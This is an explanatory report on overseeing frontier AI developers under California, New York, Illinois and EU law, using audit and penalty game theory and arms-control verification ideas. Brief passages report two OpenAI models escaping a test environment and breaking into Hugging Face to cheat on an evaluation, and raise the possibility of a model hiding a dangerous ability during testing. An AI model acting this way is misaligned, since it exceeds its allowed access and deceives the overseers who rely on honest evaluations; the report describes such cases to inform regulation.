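# Overseeing AI developers when most are honest and a few are not

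## The problem: rules for developers who differ in honesty

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Recent laws in the European Union and three American states require them to manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and to explain in writing how they do it. Someone then has to check these explanations. As in tax collection or food inspection, a public authority sets rules, most firms try to comply, a few do not, and the authority cannot identify those few from the paperwork.

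Suppose a regulator oversees twelve such developers. Each has promised in a published safety plan to test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. At the end of the year, all twelve submit similar, plausible reports stating that they ran their tests. Eleven did, but the twelfth was racing a competitor to release and ran only half its tests. The regulator has a small staff and does not know how many of the reports are false, if any.

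### Why companies break rules

After finding the missing tests, a regulator would still need to know why they are missing, because the right response depends on the reason. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed inspectors and managers in American industries from steel foundries to nursing homes. They identified three theories of why firms break the law, which were economic calculation, principled disagreement and incompetence. Inspectors threaten firms they see as calculating, negotiate with those they see as objecting on principle, and teach those they see as incompetent. The researchers warned that an agency working from a single theory does damage whenever a firm has broken the rule for another reason. Their interviews were exploratory and they did not claim a representative sample, but with some adjustment the three theories fit AI developers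 well.

An honest developer follows the rules as it understands them, whether or not it expects anyone to check. When it breaks one, it is usually because the rule can reasonably be read in two ways, and the regulator can fix this by telling the developer which reading counts. A fine would do harm, because the company's lawyers would conclude that it is safest to report as little as possible. A careless developer breaks rules through error, confusion or lack of capacity. For example, the engineer in charge of testing may have left without being replaced. This developer needs a template, a named contact and a date for closing the gap. Threats add little, because the company never decided to skip the tests.

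A strategic developer deliberately breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain by it, and it will take advantage of a patient regulator. It uses advice to find where the rules are loose, and a generous deadline lets it continue the forbidden conduct for another quarter. Only deterrence changes its behavior. Discovery must be likely enough and the resulting loss large enough, and simple arithmetic can put figures on both.

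Principled disagreement is hard to place in this scheme. A developer that thinks a rule is senseless and argues against it in public, but obeys it in the meantime, is honest. If it quietly stops obeying, it looks the same to the regulator as a strategic developer, even if it is acting on principle. The Berkeley researchers also noticed that managers who broke a rule to save money could persuade themselves afterwards that the rule had always been unreasonable. Companies can change type, too. A Californian official who regulated nursing homes told the researchers that a good home could turn bad within a couple of weeks if its staff changed.

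Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 long-run studies of corporate offending in the United States, Australia and Europe. Most of the studies found that violations were common and that a few firms accounted for a disproportionate share of those that authorities detected. This concentration may be partly an artefact, since inspectors tend to look harder at firms they have caught before. Because violations are common, "most are honest" has to mean that most violations come from firms that were trying to comply, not that most firms never break a rule.

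Besides the harm they do themselves, a few dishonest developers may lead others to break the rules. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as someone caught and punished the 5 percent. His figures were a guess based on experience, but the mechanism is plausible. It should be strong among companies racing to release models, because skipping a test can save weeks.

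### Three ways of checking

Under trust but verify, developers report on themselves and the regulator checks the reports against test logs, records of computer use, employees' accounts and outsiders' tests of the same model. This approach covers all twelve developers every year at modest cost, but it is weak when a developer controls all the evidence for a claim. California has so far built mostly the self-reporting part. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) criticizes the state's law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

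A random audit is a close examination of a developer, or of one of its claims, chosen by lottery. The regulator in the example might draw three of its twelve developers each year. Each developer then has the same chance of being audited, so a strategic developer cannot improve its odds by looking respectable. However, much of the effort goes into examining innocent developers, and if one of the twelve is a violator, the audits will miss it in three years out of four on average.

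A regulator makes a targeted inspection when it has a reason to, such as a whistleblower's letter, a test result that looks too good, or an accident. When the clue is sound, the regulator can inspect the dishonest developer and leave the honest ones alone. But a strategic developer takes care not to leave clues, while an honest one that publishes every near miss supplies many. A regulator that doesn't correct for this will spend its time inspecting the most candid developers.

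### Whom the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois draw the boundary in almost the same place. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of further training (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York first drew this line by computing power and then adopted California's revenue test, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois uses both of California's thresholds. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue therefore has only the lighter duties. From 2027, California's Department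 of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a given company is covered.

A large developer in California must write and publish a frontier AI framework setting out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also tell the state about serious incidents and about risks from models it uses internally, and it may not mislead anyone about any of this or punish employees who raise the alarm. Smaller frontier developers must produce a shorter report on each model, report incidents and be equally truthful about catastrophic risk. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes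 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent outsider from 2028, which Morrison Foerster identifies as the main novelty in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a similar framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

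Under the Californian text, each company largely writes the rule that it must then follow, so a strategic developer has a reason to promise little. The ban on misleading statements protects honest mistakes by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The duty to follow one's own framework has no such exemption, so an honest company that misreads its framework is as exposed to liability under that duty as one that ignores it.

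### How well developers kept earlier promises

Before these laws, AI companies made voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen companies, including commitments on outside testing, public reporting and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. They then looked for evidence in the sixteen companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about three quarters of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

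OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average across all sixteen companies was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights.

The scores vary widely, but they are a poor measure of honesty. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets no credit. Apple had only five months between signing and scoring. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they make neither. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. The twelfth developer in the example, whose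 report looks complete, would score as well on this scale as the other eleven.

Some promises are easier to check, such as the one twenty companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The three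 failing companies were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades probably reflect both missing answers and bad practice.

The finding about the leaders is more useful to a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if a model came near a danger line, and some of them now make stopping depend on what their competitors do. Bowles's 75 percent reasoned in much the same way. These changes aren't necessarily violations, because California lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

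### Where tax and food are poor guides

Much of the evidence on audits and inspections comes from tax offices and food agencies. Frontier AI differs from both taxes and food in ways that affect how well that evidence applies.

There are very few AI developers. A tax agency handles millions of returns, so it can audit a few thousand at random and learn which kinds of taxpayer cheat and by how much. A regulator cannot learn such patterns from twelve developers. If one breaks the rules this year, two or none may do so next year, and neither figure would help much in predicting the year after. But a regulator can get to know each of the twelve, and with enough skilled staff it could examine all of them every year, which no tax agency could do with its taxpayers.

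The harm may also be impossible to undo. An agency that finds unpaid tax can collect it with interest. Food safety is closer to AI because bad meat kills people, but an agency can still recall a batch, and the industry learns from the outbreak. Stelling and colleagues argue that the frontier AI industry cannot rely on learning this way, because some accidents could be global or irreversible and because abilities may appear before the safeguards for them do. California is concerned with catastrophes in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A tax agency would be pleased if eleven firms out of twelve complied, but in AI the twelfth could cause such a catastrophe, and a fine afterward would come too late. Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility, which has no counterpart in tax, that a model might hide a dangerous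 ability while its developer tests it. An honest company would then file a false report without knowing it.

The rules are also new. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the legislature amended it. Companies' own safety frameworks are vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, the worst, Cohere's, 8%, and the median was 18%. On grave matters such as pausing development, companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", so outsiders cannot determine whether they kept their word. The low scores partly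 reflect a young field, but they are also partly a choice, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

Gaps in the law cause trouble even when a company is candid. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the episode and then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development. The escape had triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's definition of a reportable incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a less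 forthcoming company could legally have kept quiet.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation, which came from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its makers or sabotages their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such ability, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents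 and saw no ambiguity. An honest company with a badly drafted plan could have ended up in this position, as could a careless one that noticed the gap too late or a strategic one that had counted on the wording. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

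## Setting audit rates and penalties

The twelfth developer in the example skipped half its tests because the weeks it saved were worth money. A regulator can make such violations less profitable by auditing developers more often or by making violators lose more. Legislatures usually set the penalties while regulators choose the number of audits, so a regime can easily end up with one set sensibly and the other at a useless level.

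### The deterrence rule

The standard reasoning comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968 that applied economists' usual account of choice to crime. On this account, a person commits an offence when its expected utility (the value they place on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of any other use of their time and money. Offenders may have the same motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits. Someone who gains Y from an offence and pays a fine f with probability p has an expected gain of Y − pf. If they are indifferent to risk, the offence is worthwhile to them when Y is greater than pf.

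In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo restates the income tax model that he and Michael Allingham published in 1972. A taxpayer who hides a dollar saves the tax on it, t, if nobody notices. If the tax office notices, it takes a larger sum, θ, instead of the tax. With a probability p of detection, the expected profit on the hidden dollar is t − pθ, so hiding it pays whenever t is greater than pθ. A taxpayer's dislike of risk does not change this condition, but it limits how many more dollars they hide.

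For an AI developer, p has two parts. The audit rate is the chance that the regulator examines a given developer in a given year, and the detection rate is the chance that an examination finds a violation that is there. Multiplied together, they give the catch probability. A strategic developer that cares only about expected money complies when

gain < audit rate × detection rate × penalty

Suppose, using invented figures, that the twelfth developer would gain $50 million by skipping the tests, that a violator loses $300 million if caught, and that an audit uncovers skipped tests 60% of the time. To deter cheating, the audit rate must exceed 50 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or about 28%. If the regulator audits three of the twelve developers a year, the expected loss is $45 million and cheating still pays. Four audits raise the expected loss to $60 million, which is more than the developer would gain.

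In this rule, the penalty is everything the violator loses, including any gain it has to give back. A tax evader repays the tax, but a developer that won customers by releasing early will probably keep them. If the regulator could also take away the $50 million gain, the total loss would be $350 million and three audits a year would be just enough.

Attitudes to risk matter when the regulator has to choose between more audits and larger penalties. If it raises the probability of a fine and cuts the fine by the same percentage, the offender's expected income stays the same but the risk changes. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of the fine, and people who like it respond more to the probability. He noted that judges tend to believe certainty deters better than severity, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. A company that has staked its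 future on winning a race may well like risk too. If so, an audit rate of 28% is too low, and extra audits would deter the company more than an equivalent increase in the penalty.

Taken literally, the rule predicts far more cheating than tax offices seem to face. If the penalty is twice the tax, evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half, and Sandmo puts realistic audit frequencies well below 10%. He suggests several reasons why many people still pay. They may overestimate the chance of an audit, or feel shame or guilt about cheating, which acts like an extra tax on evasion. In most Western countries, employers also report wages directly to the tax office, so a worker who hides them is almost certain to be found out even without an audit. Similarly, if an AI regulator gets evidence about testing from someone other than the developer, the chance of detecting cheating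 rises for all twelve developers at once.

### Penalty ceilings in current law

A large frontier developer in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's current maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). Illinois has the same maximums and can also charge $1,000 a day when a company fails to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). In the European Union, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

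The table sets these ceilings against the invented gain of $50 million, assuming one violation and the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Catch probability needed | Audit rate needed, at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (all three states, first violation) | 5,000% | impossible |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 1,667% | impossible |
| $60 million (EU, turnover of $2 billion) | 83% | impossible |
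| $300 million (EU, turnover of $10 billion) | 17% | 28% |
| $600 million (EU, turnover of $20 billion) | 8% | 14% |

California can fine a developer at most $1 million, so one that stands to gain $50 million from a violation would still come out $49 million ahead if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. The fine alone therefore would not deter it, however many audits the state carried out. With four audits a year, the prospect of the maximum fine outweighs only gains of less than $200,000.

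The Attorney General could try to count many violations, perhaps one for each skipped test or false statement. The penalty clauses do not define how to count them. Even if detection were certain, California would need more than 50 violations to outweigh the gain, and New York would need 18. With four audits a year, the figures rise to more than 250 in California and 85 in New York.

New York's 2026 amendment cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee analysis, reports that California's legislators cut theirs from $10 million. The original maximums would have deterred some smaller violations, but none reached $50 million.

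The European maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so it can deter the largest developers at a realistic audit rate. It is much weaker against a small company with a very strong model. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine of $60 million would not outweigh the gain from a violation even if the Commission audited the company every year, because audits miss the violation 40% of the time. Actual fines may also be lower than the maximum, because the Commission must take account of the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

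*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, and to fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. A developer with $10 billion in turnover, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose about $55 million in sales if it were kept off the European market for ten days. That is more than it would gain by skipping the tests, although its lost profit would be smaller.

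### What reputation and liability add

With a 20% chance of being caught, the total loss has to exceed $250 million. In California, at least $249 million of that must come from something other than the fine. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* mentions the loss of goodwill among the public that uses AI. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $249 million is about 2.5% of a year's sales, and a scandal over faked safety tests could plausibly cost that much if the story became public and customers cared enough to leave. The leading companies weakened their safety pledges openly, which suggests that they did not expect customers to punish them much, though lying about tests might provoke a stronger reaction. Reputation is also an imprecise penalty, because a false accusation can do nearly as much damage as a true one.

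Lawsuits work differently because they normally follow harm, and skipping a test usually causes none. Suppose skipping the tests adds a 1 in 200 chance of a billion-dollar accident. The expected liability is $5 million, or less if victims would struggle to prove that the tests would have prevented the accident. In a much larger disaster, the company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the catastrophes that worry legislators most.

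The new state laws do little to change this. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their acts. California has no express bar and lets employees sue over retaliation. The Illinois law leaves remedies under other laws intact. But a separate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would shield developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A strategic developer with a plausible report would also get that protection unless a victim could prove recklessness.

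### The inspection game with honest players

The deterrence rule treats the audit rate as a number the regulator picks. But audits cost the regulator money, and it may not want to do as many as the rule requires. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, therefore made the tax agency a player. Taxpayers report their income first, and the agency then decides which reports to audit, aiming for the most revenue after audit costs. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers" who report truthfully whatever the incentives, and the rest are strategic. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Erard and Feinstein (1994), in *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, built a similar model and found that including honest taxpayers made its predictions much more realistic.

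The same game can be played with the twelve developers. All of them report that they ran their tests. An audit costs the regulator $3 million, and catching a violator is worth $50 million to it, in harm prevented, money recovered or public credit. An audit finds something only if the developer is strategic, has actually cheated, and leaves traces that the auditors pick up. The expected return on one audit is

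share of strategic developers × chance that each cheats × 0.6 × $50 million

Even if every strategic developer cheats, the return from an audit is $30 million times the share of developers who are strategic. That covers the $3 million cost only if the share is above 10%. If one developer in twelve is strategic, or 8.3%, the return is $2.5 million, so a regulator that decides case by case will never audit. The one strategic developer can work this out and cheats every year. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the regulator never imposes it. Graetz and colleagues found the same outcome in their model when audits are expensive or strategic taxpayers are rare.

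When two of the twelve developers are strategic, the regulator's best choice depends on what those two do. If both always cheated, an audit would return an average of $5 million, more than its $3 million cost, and the regulator would audit everyone. The two would then stop cheating, audits would find nothing, and the regulator would stop auditing, which would make cheating safe again. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. Each strategic developer cheats just often enough that an audit's expected return equals its cost. This happens when 1/6 × 0.6 × $50 million × the chance of cheating equals $3 million, so the chance of cheating is 60%. The regulator audits 28% of developers, the rate at which cheating and complying are equally profitable.

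| Strategic developers among twelve | How often each cheats | Expected violations a year | Expected audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Once there are two strategic developers, adding more does not change total cheating, because each one cheats less. *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1983) found the same exact offset among taxpayers. Total cheating in equilibrium depends on the cost of an audit, the detection rate and the value the regulator places on catching a violation. If the audit cost fell to $1.5 million, expected violations would halve to 0.6 a year. Auditing would then be worthwhile even with only one strategic developer, who would cheat 60% of the time instead of always.

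The value of a catch is the most doubtful of these figures. If the regulator counted the full expected harm of a catastrophe and valued a catch at $500 million, it would audit once more than 1% of developers were strategic, and a single strategic developer would cheat only 12% of the time. But an agency is more likely to count the gain to its own budget and reputation. The game also assumes that the regulator knows how many developers are strategic, which a real regulator doesn't. Still, a manager who has seen several years of audits find nothing, and who has other uses for the money, will probably behave much as the model predicts.

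### The commitment problem and audit quotas

A regulator could try to avoid this outcome by announcing in January that it will audit four developers a year. If the strategic developer believes the announcement, it runs its tests. But once the reports are in, the regulator has no reason to spend $12 million checking them, because the audits would find nothing. The developer can foresee this, so it does not believe the announcement. Graetz and colleagues call such promises "empty threats" and exclude them from their model. This commitment problem is worst when most developers are honest.

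A binding quota takes the decision away from the regulator. If the law requires four audits a year, with developers chosen by lottery, a violator has a 20% chance of being caught and an expected loss of $60 million, so a strategic developer does better to comply. The audits cost $12 million a year. With one strategic developer, the quota prevents one violation a year, so it is worthwhile for the public if a violation does more than $12 million of expected harm. With two strategic developers, a regulator deciding case by case spends $10 million a year on audits, and 1.2 violations a year still occur. The quota prevents them all for another $2 million a year.

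The main difficulty with a quota is political. When it works, every audit comes back clean, and a legislator looking for savings sees $12 million spent on finding nothing. A quota also ties up staff who might otherwise follow a good lead, and honest developers bear costs from every audit. An agency under pressure can also meet the quota with superficial checks. If the detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, four audits would give the strategic developer an expected loss of only $30 million, and it would start cheating again. The law therefore needs to specify what an audit must include as well as how many there must be.

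Some arrangements reduce a regulator's temptation to skip audits without imposing a quota. Illinois charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering its act. If such fees also paid for audits, the agency would save nothing by cancelling audits. Publishing the number of audits completed also lets the same twelve companies judge a regulator by its record, so skipping a year would make its promise to audit the next year less credible. Publication helps only as long as the regulator's leaders care about its future credibility.

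Illinois goes further by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028, which fixes the audit rate at 100%. But its fines alone are too small to deter a strategic developer. If audits detect 60% of violations, the developer faces an expected fine of at most $600,000 for a first violation, against a gain of $50 million. The audit could still deter it if the auditor reported early enough to stop the release, or if a bad report drove away customers.

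### Whether higher penalties reduce cheating

In the late 1980s the political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that, in games of this kind, a higher penalty reduces auditing but not cheating. Suppose a legislature doubles the penalty in the two-in-twelve example from $300 million to $600 million. The audit rate that makes cheating and complying equally profitable falls from 28% to 14%, so the regulator carries out 1.7 audits a year instead of 3.3. Each strategic developer still has a 60% chance of cheating, because that figure depends only on what audits cost the regulator and what it gains from them.

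The argument is valid within the model, so critics have to challenge an assumption, such as that the regulator gains nothing from a larger fine. In the model of Graetz and colleagues, the agency counts the fine as revenue, so higher fines make audits more profitable and reduce cheating. If doubling the penalty also doubled the value of a catch to the regulator, to $100 million, each of the two strategic developers would cheat only 30% of the time. Whether this applies to AI depends on who receives the money. In Illinois the penalties go into a fund of the Attorney General, whose office brings the cases, so that office has some reason to prefer large fines. A separate inspection agency would not have that incentive.

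A second reply is that Tsebelis's result holds only for penalties above about $83 million. Below that, even auditing every developer every year will not deter a strategic one, because 0.6 × $83 million is roughly the $50 million gain. Two strategic developers would then always cheat, and the regulator would audit everyone. Raising the penalty from $1 million to $300 million would therefore cut cheating from 100% to 60%. The penalties in American state laws are far below the threshold, so Tsebelis's argument is no reason to keep them that low.

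The result also depends on how freely the regulator can adjust. An agency whose budget and staff are fixed for the year cannot halve its audits as soon as the legislature raises a penalty, so a larger fine should deter cheating in the short run, even if the agency later audits less. A legal quota prevents that later decline. If the law guarantees four audits a year, cheating is still profitable under a $200 million penalty but not under a $300 million one. A $600 million penalty would allow the legislature to cut the quota to two audits and save $6 million. Penalties and audit numbers therefore need to be set together. McCubbin, who reviewed models of tax enforcement for the US Treasury, similarly concluded that tax policymakers and administrators may need to coordinate closely.

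### How high a penalty can go

Higher penalties allow fewer audits. Becker pointed out that when offenders are indifferent to risk, lowering the probability of conviction and raising the fine in proportion deters them just as well and costs less. By this reasoning, the cheapest policy is a tiny probability of conviction and a huge fine. In the example, a penalty of $3 billion would require only one audit every three years among all twelve developers.

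Pruzhansky objects that the advice ignores how each side reacts to the other. A regulator that never checks gives people no reason to fear the fine, however large it is. Fines also have practical limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that point does not deter it further. Courts and legislators resist penalties far out of proportion to the offence, and European law requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive.

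False alarms also limit how high penalties can be. A false alarm is a finding or suspicion of wrongdoing against an honest developer, and some will lead to penalties. If penalties are high enough, honest developers may stay out of the regulated market. In a simple model posted on an internet forum in 2026, the "fine window" is the range of fines large enough to make cheating unprofitable but small enough that honest developers still want to take part.

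The model's figures are invented and could stand for billions of euros. Taking part is worth 0.48 to a developer, and following the rules costs 0.20. A developer that cheats saves that 0.20, gains another 0.35 and spends 0.10 on hiding the violation, for a net profit of 0.45. It has a 50% chance of being fined, while an honest developer has a 6% chance of being fined by mistake. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a fine by 44 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 1.02 (0.45 ÷ 0.44) to deter it. An honest developer keeps 0.28 after its costs, so it will stay only if the fine is below 4.67 (0.28 ÷ 0.06).

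This window closes quickly as mistakes become more common. If honest developers faced a 19% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to be between 1.45 and 1.47. At 20%, it would have to be at least 1.50 but no more than 1.40, so no fine would work. The upper limit also depends on how much of the industry takes part because, in the model, belonging is worth more when more competitors are bound by the same rules. The figures above are for a regime that covers 60% of frontier AI capacity. If coverage fell to 30%, an honest developer would keep only 0.04, the highest tolerable fine would be 0.67, and again no fine would work.

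Suppose auditors carry out four audits a year across the twelve developers, and 5% of audits of honest developers wrongly end in the full penalty. An honest developer then has a 1.7% chance of paying the penalty each year, compared with 20% for a violator. To deter cheating, the penalty must now exceed $273 million, up from $250 million when there were no mistakes, because honest developers also risk being penalized. Suppose also that the smallest honest developer earns $20 million a year from the regulated market after compliance costs. It will leave if the penalty goes above $1.2 billion. If auditors made such mistakes 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least $375 million to deter cheating, but the small developer would leave if it went above $300 million.

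Only more accurate audits would help, because more frequent audits raise the chance of a penalty by the same proportion for honest and dishonest developers. With these figures, a workable penalty exists only if an audit is at least three and a half times as likely to catch a violator as to wrongly find an honest developer in violation.

Legal safeguards therefore also allow larger penalties, because they make wrongful ones less likely. Before the European Commission can fine a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. In the American states, the Attorney General has to win a civil case. Vague rules, such as the framework wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, reduce the largest penalty that honest developers will tolerate.

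## Trust but verify: checking what developers report

An auditor who suspects that a developer skipped half its tests needs evidence from another source, because a careful liar will pass an audit that relies only on the developer's own evidence. Arms-control negotiators faced the same problem in the 1980s, and AI regulators have borrowed their method and their slogan, "trust but verify."

### From missiles to models

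"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to repeat to Mikhail Gorbachev, most famously when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where it kept them, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors from the other side visited the declared sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Each government also gathered its own evidence by satellite. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

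Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors could visit only places that the other side had listed, and their visits ended in 2001, on the treaty's own schedule. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a missile that the treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Checking a declaration is a good way to find errors in it, but a poor way to find omissions. An AI regulator has the same trouble finding a model that a developer never mentions.

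*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the slogan to AI, with principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the working group that wrote the report. SB 53 was an attempt to carry out its recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

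*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. The law should ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose how well those precautions work, while public bodies check the claims.

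California's law is weak on checking what developers report. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of an independent audit mandate and of a dedicated regulator among the law's main gaps. The Carnegie writers are more hopeful, but they too want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of them have since taken jobs at organizations with a stake in the law, one at Anthropic and one at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

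### Declare, cross-check, question, examine

A full regime has four steps. All twelve developers in the example declare which models they have trained, which tests they ran and what went wrong during the year. The regulator's staff check each declaration against records from other people. If the two do not match, the staff send the developer written questions, with a deadline and a penalty for false answers. If the answers do not explain the mismatch, inspectors examine the developer's logs, test the model and interview employees.

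Each step costs more than the one before and covers fewer companies. Suppose a cross-check costs $50,000, a round of questions $200,000 and a full examination $3 million. If cross-checks of twelve developers turn up three declarations that don't match other records, and one of those three developers cannot explain why, the year's work costs $4.2 million. Fully examining all twelve would cost $36 million.

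The saving depends entirely on checking reports against outside records. The twelfth developer's report is complete and plausible, so nobody will question that developer unless an outside record contradicts the report.

### What developers must declare

In California, a large frontier developer must review its published framework at least once a year, and its report on each new model must state how far outsiders took part in the risk assessments. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years, so a later investigator can compare what the developer wrote at the time with the facts.

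New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of this and gives developers less time to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that developers keep ready for the regulator. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the extra duties of developers whose models pose "systemic" risks. These include evaluating the model, testing it against attack, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The EU act presumes that a model poses such risks if more than 10^25 computing operations were used in training, a tenth of the American threshold.

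| Event | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Change to the safety plan | Publication within 30 days | Publication within 30 days | Signatories of the code of practice send it to the AI Office within five business days |
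| Serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; for signatories, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

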